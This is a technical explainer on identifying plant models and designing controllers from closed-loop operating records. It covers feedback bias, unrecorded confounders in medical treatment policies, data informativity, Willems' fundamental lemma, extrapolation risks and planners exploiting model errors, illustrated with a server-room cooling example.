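| Necessary knowledge | A noise model flexible enough for the real disturbances | The controller's exact rule | Neither the rule nor an exact noise model, if the log contains the targets |
| Typical failure | The noise model is too simple | The real controller departs from its documented rule | The target hardly moves the actions |

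In the indirect approach, an error in the assumed operator rule leads to an error in the estimated model. If the documentation gives a gain of 0.8 but the operator uses 0.6, the temperature responds by 0.3 degrees and the engineer calculates b = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The joint approach still gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Enqvist lists saturation as one source of such errors, since a controller may command more than the fans can deliver. The indirect approach is therefore a doubtful choice for records from human operators, who follow no exact rule.

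A common joint method has two stages. The engineer first models how the actions respond to the target and uses this model to compute the part of each action that the target caused. The engineer then fits the plant model using only that part of each action. The Linköping solutions report accurate results from this method, even with an output-error model in the second stage.

The joint approach's weakness is that it divides one estimate by another. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) point out in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* that noise can bring the divisor close to zero, so the variance of the result may be infinite for a finite log. They also confirm that estimates are poor at frequencies where the existing controller works well. For a given test signal, a plant with excellent temperature control therefore provides less accurate information about slow temperature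 changes than one with mediocre control.

Sources differ on how much accuracy the indirect and joint approaches sacrifice. Enqvist describes both as typically less accurate than direct fitting. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found equal variances for all the methods they compared. Their result holds in the limit of many parameters and even more data, which they acknowledge may hide differences between the methods. For a small model with a correct noise description, direct fitting is probably the better choice. For large models they derived the variance as

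(parameters / rows) × (disturbance power / power of the actions that the target causes)

Actions that only respond to disturbances do not appear in this formula, however large they are. With the indirect and joint methods, the result also holds when the noise model is wrong.

### Networks with the controller built in

*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* applies the indirect approach to neural networks. Its model combines a copy of the known controller with a trainable network that is stable for any weights. The network learns how the plant under control responds to a recorded test signal. If r is a nudge to the fans in the small room, this response is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5r(t). Removing the operator's rule gives 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1, so a stable network yields the correct unstable plant. *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop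 Data* had earlier restricted linear models to stabilized plants in the same way.

The paper on neural identification tested the method on a simulated robot that a simple controller steers to a target position. With weak test signals, an ordinary direct network explained 99.0 per cent of the variance in the robot's position under the old controller, and the new method 99.5 per cent. With the controller removed, the direct network explained 84 per cent and the new method 94 per cent. As with the heat exchanger in the previous section, testing under the old controller hid most of the difference. The method requires knowing the exact controller and recording the test signal, and the proof that it finds the true plant covers only linear systems.

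The paper also states that direct methods work only for stable plants, while Enqvist's lecture states that they can handle unstable ones. The two differ because they compute predictions differently. The networks in the paper predict 100 steps from the recorded actions alone, and with a = 1.1 a small initial error would grow almost 14,000-fold over those steps. Enqvist's predictor corrects itself with each new measurement, so such errors don't accumulate.

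Removing feedback bias leaves other errors in place. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes identification error, which arises while fitting the records, from action error, which arises when the fitted network begins to influence the plant. Lippi trained a network on 150 samples of small swings from a simulated unstable oscillator, then froze its weights and had it assist the original controller on much larger swings. The system diverged in 64 of 100 trials. Lippi also tried an identification method that considers only plants the controller stabilizes. This removed the feedback bias, but the frozen model still distorted the size of the swings by 48 per cent.

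However, the new task involved larger swings, at which a cubic force that had been negligible in training became significant. Much of the failure may therefore come from the change of task rather than the network's influence on the plant.

### When the operator knows more than the log

Everything so far assumes that the operator responds to measurements in the log. The telephone call about the nine o'clock job breaks this assumption, and one equation is enough to show the result. Let y be the change in temperature, d an incoming heat load that the operator can see but nobody records, and u the amount of cooling. In this example a positive u cools the room:

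y = -u + 2d

The operator sets u = 1.5d, which offsets three quarters of the load. Substituting d = u/1.5 gives y = -u + 4u/3 = u/3. In the records, each unit of cooling comes with a temperature rise of a third of a degree. The fit is perfect, so an engineer has no leftover errors to examine. A controller using this model to lower the temperature by one degree would reduce cooling by three units, which would raise the temperature by three degrees.

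Suppose that the operator also varies the cooling at random, with variance s², and that d has a variance of 1. The variance of u is then 2.25 + s², and the fitted slope is

-1 + 3/(2.25 + s²)

| Variance of the random part, s² | Fitted slope | Slope using the random part as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Undefined |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | -1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | -1 |
| 2.25 | -0.33 | -1 |
| 6.75 | -0.67 | -1 |
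| 27.75 | -0.90 | -1 |

The fitted slope has the right sign only when s² exceeds 0.75. At s² = 2.25, where the random part varies as much as the operator's deliberate response, the fitted effect is still only a third of the true one. A longer log doesn't change any value in the middle column.

The last column assumes the log records the random part separately. The engineer can then divide the random part's covariance with the temperature change by its covariance with the cooling, which gives -s²/s² = -1. The amount of random variation now affects only the estimate's precision, so recording why an action varied can be more useful than making it vary widely.

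Recording the load d would also help, but not by itself. If the operator always sets u = 1.5d, then y = -u + 2d and y = u/3 fit equally well, as do many other models. Recording d then replaces a wrong answer with a tie between models, like those in the previous section. If d is recorded and u also varies randomly, even slightly, an ordinary regression recovers both coefficients, -1 and 2.

### Sepsis and the reasons doctors do not write down

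Medical records contain many such decisions. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a treatment policy learned from intensive-care records. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The system analysed the records of 96,000 US patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. It estimated the average result of each treatment in each recorded condition, then calculated the policy with the highest expected 90-day survival. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the policy's.

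That pattern could appear even if the doses made no difference. In an imaginary example, 1,000 patients look identical in the records. Doctors treat 900 of them fully, and 20 per cent of these die whatever the dose. For the other 100, doctors and families have decided on comfort care, so the drugs stop and 90 die. The policy recommends a dose that 600 of the fully treated patients received. Mortality is 20 per cent among those 600. Among the remaining 400 it is 37.5 per cent, because 60 of the 300 fully treated patients and 90 of the 100 in comfort care die. Matching the policy appears to save lives, although the whole difference comes from a decision the records don't contain.

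Soon after the paper was published, Jeter and colleagues (2019) asked in the title of their reply whether the system learns optimal treatment. They also complained that machine learning in health care had relatively little oversight. Komorowski's group responded to several reviews of its work with a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

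Researchers were still discussing the comfort-care problem in 2026. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compared two models trained on intensive-care records. The first imitated doctors' doses using the patient's condition and earlier doses. The second did not use earlier doses as input, and its training gave extra weight to rows in which doctors gave treatment. The first model fitted held-out records far better, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and scored slightly higher on a standard estimate of a policy's value.

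Ren and Liao then changed only one input, the blood lactate level. High lactate is a sign of severe shock, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment. The imitator's doses fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels, while the other model's doses rose steadily by about 10 per cent. Ren and Liao attribute the fall to patients whose doctors had moved them to comfort care.

This explanation is plausible, but the records contain no labels for comfort care that could confirm it. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of readings that may be rare in real patients, and either model could behave oddly on them. The second model's better result does not show that it removed the confounding, because its correction weights depend only on recorded conditions and can't adjust for an unrecorded decision. The extra weight on active treatment may have pushed its doses up regardless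 of the cause. Still, the test revealed dangerous behaviour in the model that fitted the records better.

### Putting limits on a hidden reason

When nobody recorded the reason and no instrument exists, an engineer can still bound how much a hidden factor could have distorted the estimate. In the cooling example with s² = 1, the fitted slope is -0.08 and the standard deviation of the cooling is 1.8. Suppose the engineer is confident that unrecorded heat moves the temperature with a standard deviation of at most 2 degrees. That heat can then distort the slope by at most 2/1.8 = 1.11 in either direction, so the true effect lies between -1.19 and 1.03.

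The engineer can't tell from this range whether cooling lowers the temperature. If the engineer also knows that operators never respond to extra heat by cooling less, the distortion can only be upward. The range then narrows to between -1.19 and -0.08, which is entirely negative and contains the true value of -1. This assumption comes from knowledge of the operators, and the engineer can't check it in the log.

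For sequences of decisions the calculation is harder, because a hidden reason may have influenced every step. Namkoong and colleagues published a method for this problem in 2020, as did Kallus and Zhou. Medical researchers also use a simpler measure, the E-value. It is a risk ratio that measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an apparent benefit.

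A learned policy's apparent benefit can have a high E-value and still be spurious. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for preventing blood clots on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. With a reward that Rhee describes as typical practice, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors, with a gain of 0.0069 and an E-value of 4.70. Adding a penalty for patients whose condition worsened within 72 hours raised the gain to 0.0101 and the E-value to 18.37. But both rewards came mainly from patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

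The E-value concerns hidden factors, so it could not detect this confounding factor, which was in the records and had entered through the reward. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could also remove up to 27 per cent of a real treatment effect, but that is much less than the 75 per cent by which the gain fell. Rhee also computed the E-value of 18.37 from the gain divided by its standard error, so a more precise estimate of the same small gain would produce a higher E-value, even though a hidden factor could explain the gain away just as easily.

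## When is incomplete data still enough to design a controller?

An engineer who can't work out b from the operator's log may still be able to design a safe controller. The models that fit the log form a line, the pairs (0.7 + 0.8b', b'), and one of them describes the true room. A gain that stabilizes every model on that line also stabilizes the true room, so the engineer doesn't need to know which model is correct.

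Under a new gain k, a fitting room multiplies each deviation by

0.7 + 0.8b' - kb' = 0.7 + (0.8 - k)b'

and the room is stable if this number lies between -1 and 1. If b' could be anything, only k = 0.8 passes. For any other gain, some large positive or negative b' pushes the multiplier out of the stable range. Without outside help, then, the log certifies only the gain that the operator was already using.

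Physics can supply that help. Suppose one unit of fan speed changes the heat removed by 10 kilowatts, or 3,000 kilojoules over a five-minute step. If warming the room by one degree takes between 3,750 and 10,000 kilojoules, b' lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Every gain between 0.425 and 2.925 then stabilizes every room that fits. The table gives the results for other assumptions. Its last column shows the smallest limit on the multiplier's absolute value that a single gain can guarantee in all the remaining rooms.

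| Assumption about b' | Gains certified as stable | Smallest guaranteed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 only | 0.70 |
| Positive | 0.8 only | 0.70 |
| Between -0.8 and 0.8 | 0.425 to 1.175 | 0.70 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 0.425 to 2.925 | 0.70 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.425 to 2.925 | 0.32 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0 |

Stability depends on the upper limit on the fans' effect, because a controller becomes dangerous when the fans are stronger than the engineer thinks. The lower limit lets the engineer guarantee an improvement over the operator, who removes 30 per cent of each deviation. If the fans might have no effect, no gain can guarantee more than that. With a lower limit of 0.3, a gain of about 2.07 removes at least 68 per cent.

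The engineer can't check these limits in the log. The pair (1.5, 1) fits the log as well as the true pair does, and in that room a gain of 2.9 would give a multiplier of -1.4, which is unstable. A gain of 2.07 would be stable there and in any fitting room with b' up to 1.33, so a gain well inside the certified range is a prudent choice. The certificate also assumes that the linear equation holds for actions larger than any in the log. When the room is two degrees too warm, a gain of 2.07 requires an action of about -4.1, but the operator never went beyond -1.6.

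### Informative for what?

*Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general theory of this argument. Data are informative for identification if only the true plant fits them, and informative for stabilization if one controller stabilizes every plant that fits them. Both definitions assume noise-free data.

For a linear plant with n numbers in its state and m in its action, the recorded states and actions form a table with n + m columns. The data identify the plant if and only if no column is a weighted sum of the others. This rank condition fails in the small room, where the action column is always -0.8 times the state column.

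To test whether the data are informative for stabilization, the engineer in the small room example weights the rows of data so that the recorded deviations sum to one degree. The same weights applied to the recorded actions give an action for a one-degree deviation, and applied to the recorded next deviations they give the result of that action. The data are informative for stabilization if and only if some choice of weights gives a result smaller than one degree in size. In the operator's log, every choice gives an action of -0.8 and a result of 0.7, so the log passes the test but yields only one possible controller. Plants with several state variables need one set of weights for each variable.

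Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with two state variables, one action and only two recorded steps. The plant is unstable, and identifying it would take at least three steps, but the two steps are enough to determine a gain that stabilizes every plant consistent with them. That gain reproduces both recorded actions exactly, so here too the data confirm a rule that matches past actions.

The theory is more useful when some actions varied independently. Suppose the room has two identical banks of fans, each with an effect of 0.25, and the operator applies the usual rule to both but adds random nudges to the first. The log then determines the first bank's effect, 0.25, and the combination a - 0.8b₂ = 0.9, where b₂ is the effect of the second bank. If the second bank keeps the operator's rule, the room follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.25u₁(t), apart from disturbances. The engineer can then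 redesign the first bank's controller freely without knowing a or b₂ separately. For example, a gain of 3.6 removes the whole deviation in one step.

A single controller has to stabilize every plant that fits the data, because the engineer can't tell which of these plants is the real one. Suppose the log contains one row, with a deviation of 0, an action of 1 and a next deviation of 1. This row shows that b = 1 but gives no information about a. The gain has to be between 0 and 2 if a is 1, and between -2 and 0 if a is -1, so no gain works for both.

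Finding the best controller usually takes more data than finding a stable one. The linear quadratic regulator minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions over an unlimited horizon. Van Waarde and colleagues proved that designing one requires data that identify the plant, except in a degenerate case where the best action is to do nothing. They reached a similar conclusion for controllers that receive only some measurements instead of the full state, provided that no recorded action was a fixed combination of the others.

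The best gain is harder to find, as the small room shows. The gain that removes the deviation in one step falls from 3.13 to 1.68 as b' rises from 0.3 to 0.8. An engineer who picks 0.3 as a plausible value and computes the best gain for it gets 3.13, which is outside the certified range.

Many recent methods compute a controller directly from data without fitting a model first. The survey *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* suggests that the choice between direct and model-based design is perhaps not the most fundamental one, since neither works if the data are not informative for the task. The operator's log supports this view, because a direct method must still work for every room on the line, even if it never estimates a and b.

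### The price of noise

With disturbances, even a well-excited log no longer determines the plant exactly. *From noisy data to feedback controllers* (van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi, 2020) assumes a known limit on the total size of the disturbances, but nothing about their statistics. Under a mild technical condition, it gives an exact test for whether one gain stabilizes every plant consistent with the data and that limit, in the sense that a single measure of distance from the target shrinks in all of them. The size of the calculation doesn't grow with the length of the record.

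They tried the test on an unstable simulated plant with three state variables, two random actions and 20 time steps. At the lowest noise level, it produced a stabilizing controller for all 100 datasets. When the limit on the squared size of each disturbance was almost five times higher, it did so for 73. The actions were also random in a second simulation, of a fighter aircraft, so these results show the harm from noise in a proper experiment. Operating records have the added problem of missing excitation. The same paper proves that any gain certified for all fitting plants must still be a combination of recorded states and actions, so in the small room, the operator's 0.8 is still the only candidate when there is noise.

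The limit on the noise is also prior knowledge, and it affects the result. In the aircraft simulation, tightening a correct but loose limit by about a tenth, with the noise level unchanged, reduced the squared measure of how strongly disturbances affect the aircraft from 3.58 to 2.71.

The small room has the same sensitivity. Its disturbances never exceed 0.6 degrees. If the engineer cautiously assumes a limit of 0.7, even an endless log narrows the operator's multiplier only to between 0.65 and 0.75, and with b' between 0.3 and 0.8 the range of certified gains shrinks to between about 0.49 and 2.86. If the engineer assumes 0.5, a long log will eventually contain rows that no single room could produce under that limit, which exposes the mistake. A short log may not contain such rows, and the certificate could then exclude the true room. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Sasahara,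 2025) extends the theory beyond disturbances of this kind to perturbations of the data themselves.

### Building predictions from recorded windows

Many direct methods rest on the fundamental lemma, a theorem that Willems and co-authors published in 2005. It applies to linear plants that have no disturbances and whose actions can steer the state anywhere. If the recorded actions are varied enough, the weighted sums of L-step windows from the record are exactly the L-step behaviours the plant can produce.

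In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) state the requirement as persistent excitation of order n + L. This requires a record of at least (n + L)(m + 1) - 1 steps. For two-step windows in the small room, the order is 3 and the record needs at least five steps.

Five steps are enough. Suppose there are no disturbances, the room starts at its target, and somebody slows the fans by one unit at the third step only. The deviations are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.55, which gives four windows.

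| Window | First action | Second action | First deviation | Second deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -0.46 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | -1.36 |
| Steps 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | -1.36 | -0.46 | 1 | 0.42 | |

The weighted sum is the best plan from the MPC example at the start. It correctly predicts, without an estimate of a or b, that an action of -1.36 reduces a deviation of one degree to 0.42. Data-driven predictive control searches over the weights instead of using a fitted model. With noisy data, the windows no longer combine exactly. Schoellig and colleagues list suitable tuning of the regularization, typically a penalty on large weights, among the method's requirements.

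No weighted sum of windows from the operator's log gives this plan. Every window satisfies u = -0.8x at both steps, so every weighted sum does too. Any sum that starts at one degree therefore has a first input of -0.8, whereas the plan starts with -1.36.

Checking only the actions could miss this problem. Because disturbances keep moving the temperature, the operator's actions look random and pass the test for persistent excitation at any order. But the lemma assumes that the recorded actions are the only input, and here the disturbances are a second, unrecorded input. The engineer has to check the states and actions together, as in the rank condition above.

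Existing records are usually long enough. For a server room with 80 state variables, 22 actions and ten-step windows, the minimum is 2,069 steps, or about a week at five-minute intervals. The data can also come from several separate records, such as those from a plant with occasional shutdowns. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves that the lemma still holds in this case if the records are varied enough collectively.

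An input that falls short of the excitation requirement is sometimes enough, but an engineer who doesn't know the plant can't count on it. Shakouri and colleagues give an example in which a single pulse works although its order is too low, and Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021), in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, prove that the lemma's conditions can be relaxed. But Shakouri and colleagues also prove that an input works for every controllable plant only if it has the full order. For plants with one action, they also show that if the order is too low, almost any controllable plant has a starting state from which the record is deficient.

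The same phrase has another meaning in adaptive control, where the model keeps updating while the plant runs. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. Willems' condition concerns one finite record, so a single good experiment can satisfy it. The adaptive control condition is older and can't be met by a single experiment, because it requires enough variation in every time window of a fixed length for as long as the plant runs.

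### Where the model has to be accurate

A wrong model can be good enough for designing a small change to the operator's rule. The false pair (0.78, 0.1) predicts a multiplier of 0.69 for a gain of 0.9, close to the true value of 0.65. For a gain of 2.2, it predicts 0.56 when the true value is 0. The error for a gain k is (k - 0.8)(b - b'), so it grows as k moves away from the operator's gain of 0.8.

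In identification for control, the engineer judges a model by how well the resulting controller works, not by how close the model's parameters are to the truth. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and de Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, asked how to collect a fixed number of rows if the model will be used only to design a controller. They measured the variance of the difference between the plant's output under the ideal controller and its output under the one designed from data. They concluded that the data should be collected in closed loop. For two common design goals, making the output vary as little as possible and making the loop behave like a chosen reference model, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal controller.

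The one-step design for the small room shows the reason. Suppose the fans follow a gain k₀ plus random nudges while the log is recorded. The engineer estimates b and the multiplier under k₀, then sets the new gain to k₀ plus the multiplier divided by b. Suppose the estimate of the multiplier is exact but the estimate of b is too low, at 0.4. If k₀ is the operator's gain of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7, so the new gain is 0.8 + 0.7/0.4 = 2.55 and the true multiplier becomes -0.175. If k₀ is already the ideal gain of 2.2, the multiplier is 0, so the error in b has no effect and the new gain is 2.2 + 0/0.4 = 2.2.

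Hjalmarsson and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- The plant is linear and constant over time, with one action and one measurement. The model family contains it, so the only errors are random ones.
- The engineer fits the model directly to actions and measurements, and the design uses both the plant model and the noise model.
- At each frequency, the controller depends smoothly on the model at that frequency. This generally excludes some standard designs, including those that minimize a quadratic cost from noisy measurements.
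- The record is long, and the data satisfy the usual conditions for identification in closed loop.

The last assumption excludes the operator's log, which has no nudges. The theorem therefore shows that feedback can improve an informative experiment, but it doesn't apply to ordinary records that lack excitation.

The ideal controller is unknown before the experiment, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose collecting data in two stages. The first stage runs in open loop, and the second runs under a controller designed from the first stage's data. They prove that this gives a better final controller than open-loop data alone if the record is long enough, a large enough share of it comes from the second stage, and the best controller for the experiment stabilizes the system.

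In simulations with 1,000 rows, open-loop data led to 14 times as much performance loss as data collected under the ideal controller, and 74 times as much when the test signal was weaker. The two-stage scheme did almost as well as the ideal for most ways of dividing the rows between stages. These ratios overstate the benefit of closed-loop data, because the ideal-controller experiments also had about 9 and 54 times more variance in the actions. With equal variance, the improvement was still more than 50 per cent. When the first stage was too short, the provisional controller sometimes made the plant unstable, and the averages exclude those runs.

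### Other knowledge that can replace excitation

The limits on b' came from conservation of energy, which holds in every room, but an engineer can put the wrong numbers into the calculation. Suppose the calculation counts all the metal in the servers, although most of it barely warms up within five minutes. If warming the room by one degree in one step really takes only 2,000 kilojoules, b is 1.5, and the gain of 2.07 gives a multiplier of about -1.2, which is unstable. The opposite mistake does less harm. If clogged filters had halved the fans' effect to 0.25 throughout the log, the same gain would still be stable, with a multiplier of 0.38 instead of the guaranteed 0.32.

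It is often easier to know the sign of an effect than its size. As the table at the start of this section shows, knowing the sign alone does not certify any new gains, but knowing it together with an upper limit on the size raises the highest certified gain from 1.175 to 2.925. The sign can change with conditions, however. For example, if the chilled water supply fails, running the fans faster no longer cools the room, and the heat from their motors warms it.

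Knowing the plant's layout can also make up for some missing data. If the fans in one aisle can't affect a distant aisle, the engineer can set that effect to zero instead of estimating it from data. *Data-informativity conditions for structured linear systems with implications for dynamic networks* derives conditions that account for such zeros and for subsystems that are already known, and therefore require fewer outside test signals. Setting the effect to zero is wrong if air leaks over the top of the racks.

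When two parts of a plant are symmetric, data about one can stand in for data about the other. In the room with two banks of fans, the log determined the first bank's effect and the combination a - 0.8b₂ = 0.9. If the engineer knows that the banks are identical, b₂ is also 0.25 and a is 1.1, so nudging one bank is enough to determine the whole model. But if worn bearings have weakened the second bank's effect, the engineer can't tell from the log, because that bank never moved independently. The linear equation also assumes a doubtful symmetry, since it treats a room that is too cold as the mirror image of one that is too warm.

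Zhan and colleagues built physical knowledge of this kind into a controller for commercial server rooms. Prior knowledge can also be learned from other plants. In in-context system identification, engineers train a network on records from many plants, often simulated ones. The network then uses a short log from a new plant to predict how that plant will behave next, without further training. For this to help with new controllers, the training examples must include control actions that depart from the old rule after the logged period, because otherwise the network can predict well without learning what the actions do.

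Pretraining can't add information about the new plant that its log lacks. Suppose the training rooms had values of b spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, unrelated to anything visible in the operator's log. The predictions with the lowest squared error then use the average, 0.55, and the one-step gain for that value is 2.07. The physical limits gave the same gain, and it fails in the same way if the true b is 1.5. The network would still predict the operator's log accurately, so the engineer couldn't detect the problem from the log. Another engineer can at least question the physical limits, because they are stated as numbers, but the limits of a training set may be hard to find.

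A pretrained network might also use the operator's behaviour to help infer b. If operators in the training rooms generally used low gains where the fans were powerful, a gain of 0.8 would be evidence about b, as long as the new operator had the same habits. But a cautious newcomer with weak fans could produce the same log as an experienced operator with strong ones. A few random changes to the fan settings would provide evidence about b that doesn't depend on the operator's habits, though the network may still predict poorly for a room unlike any in its training.

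## What happens when a learned controller leaves the recorded region?

So far the small room has followed the same linear equation at every temperature. But the operator always kept the room within two degrees of its target, so the log contains no evidence that the equation holds outside that range.

In one hypothetical room, the equation holds at every temperature. In a second, it holds up to two degrees above target, where a protective switch turns off the chiller, and from then on the room gains two extra degrees at every step. No disturbance in either room exceeds 0.6 degrees, so the operator's rule keeps both within two degrees of target. Given the same disturbances, the two rooms produce identical logs for as long as the operator runs them.

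Suppose an engineer wants to save chilled water by running the room three degrees warmer. A learning method that receives only the log must return the same controller for both rooms. The rule u = -0.6 - 2.2(x - 3) would hold the first room at three degrees above target, apart from disturbances. In the second room, the chiller switches off before the temperature gets that high. Even if the fans then speed up by their maximum of 2 units, the deviation rises from 2 degrees to 3.2, 4.5 and 6.0 over the next three steps. At the seventh step it passes 12 degrees, the point at which the servers fail.

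Safe control is still possible, because a controller that keeps the room within two degrees of target is safe in both rooms. But the engineer can't get a guarantee for conditions outside the log, and the controller can't always avoid them. Suppose a heatwave pushes the room to three degrees above target, and that in a third room the fans' effect reverses when the temperature is more than two degrees above target. Lowering the temperature requires speeding up the fans by more than 0.6 units in the first room and slowing them down by more than 0.6 units in the third, so no action works in both.

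*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) defines a starting state as safe only if every system that fits both the data so far and the engineer's prior assumptions would stay within the plant's limits from that state. New data can only remove candidate systems, so the set of safe states never shrinks. Without prior assumptions, safe learning is impossible, because for any starting state one can imagine a system that quickly leaves the limits.

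Flexible models can fail outside the recorded region even with unlimited data from inside it. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) studied systems whose long-run behaviour depends on where they start. They proved that if all the data come from starting states that lead to one behaviour, infinitely many models fit perfectly there and are wrong elsewhere. They then trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on a simulated oscillator with two resting points, using data from around only one. All three kinds failed to reproduce the other resting point.

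The networks could represent both resting points, and did so when the data covered both. But when Göring and colleagues retrained networks that were already accurate everywhere on data from only one side, the error on the other side rose about 20-fold, while the error on the side they were retrained on hardly changed. These systems had no controller, but the same thing could happen when engineers keep updating a plant model with routine data.

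### Assumptions that exclude the second room

One useful assumption is that the plant's behaviour changes smoothly. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) assumes that the model's error changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two combinations of state and action. The error at a new point is then at most the error at a recorded point plus L times the distance between them. This assumption excludes the second room's switch, which causes a sudden jump that no finite L fits.

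For the false pair (0.78, 0.1) from earlier sections, L is 0.51. At one degree too warm, the MPC planner's first action is -1.36, which is 0.44 away from the operator's line. The bound is 0.51 × 0.44 = 0.22 degrees, which equals the false pair's error there. But the engineer couldn't have estimated L from the log, because the error is zero everywhere on the operator's line and the estimate would be zero too. Knuth and colleagues estimate L from independent samples across the region where the planner will operate, and they assume the plant has no random disturbances.

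A limit on the size of unknown effects also helps. Suppose the engineer knows a and b, and knows that unmodelled effects add at most h degrees per step. With the fans at full speed and the worst disturbance, a room that starts x degrees above target will be at most 1.1x - 1 + 0.6 + h degrees above it after one step. The fans can therefore stop the room from getting any warmer if it starts no more than 4 - 10h degrees above target. This limit is four degrees if h is zero and three if h is 0.1, so each extra tenth of a degree of uncertainty shrinks the safe region by one degree.

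The engineer may also know the form of the equations. Göring and colleagues tested a method that builds a model from a list of candidate terms. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one side usually determines the system everywhere. When they left out the oscillator's cubic term, the model was at best correct near the data.

Building partial physical knowledge into a model may not be enough to keep its predictions accurate outside the recorded region. *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) considers networks that conserve energy by construction. Such a network can conserve its learned energy exactly and still predict regular motion at settings where the true system has become chaotic.

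### Why planners find their models' mistakes

A planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and a plan can have a low predicted cost because the model is wrong about it. The table shows this for the false pair (0.78, 0.1). The cost is the sum of squared deviations after a start at one degree, with each step counting 10 per cent less than the one before.

| Gain | Cost predicted by the false pair | True cost |
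|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the operator) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 2.2 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 3.6 | 1.19 | 1.79 |
| 7.8 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

The model's prediction is perfect for the operator's gain, but a planner that uses the model will choose 7.8, the only gain in the table that makes the room unstable. Researchers call this model exploitation.

A planner can underestimate the cost of the plan it chooses even if the model is right on average. Suppose it compares plans that all have a true cost of 1, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. That estimate averages 0.69 for ten plans, 0.50 for a hundred and 0.35 for a thousand, so the prediction becomes more misleading as the planner searches more plans.

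Errors also tend to be larger where data are scarce, which makes unfamiliar plans more likely to have the lowest estimated cost. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warned that a model may greatly underestimate costs in rarely sampled regions and so lead the learned policy there. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same effect in planners that adjust their actions by following the model's gradients.

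*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal in ranking, where the model ranks one policy above another but the second performs better on the real system. The gains 2.2 and 7.8 are such a pair. The paper proves that reversals exist for any imperfect model if the policies can be varied slightly in every direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies have equal value. If a small change to a policy improves the predicted result but worsens the real one, the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the predicted and real rankings must be the same.

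The theorem covers plants with finitely many states and actions, and a reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead one can plan if reversals up to a size ε are acceptable. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The longest safe horizon is

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 - ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

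For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times further ahead takes a model a hundred times more accurate.

Exploitation is sometimes mild. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step may have helped. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its performance, by about 2.1 points at a horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 at 30. Planners that followed gradients overestimated by about as much as those that sampled plans at random. Much of the overestimate may come from the estimate of long-run value, which the training method is designed to set high.

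### How errors grow over a rollout

A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose the model errs by at most ε at each step, and the true plant multiplies the difference between any two states by at most L when both receive the same actions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the error after k steps is then at most

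ε (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(k-1))

In the small room, L is 1.1 for a fixed sequence of actions. A one-step error of 0.1 degrees can grow to 0.6 after five steps, 1.6 after ten, and 5.7 after twenty.

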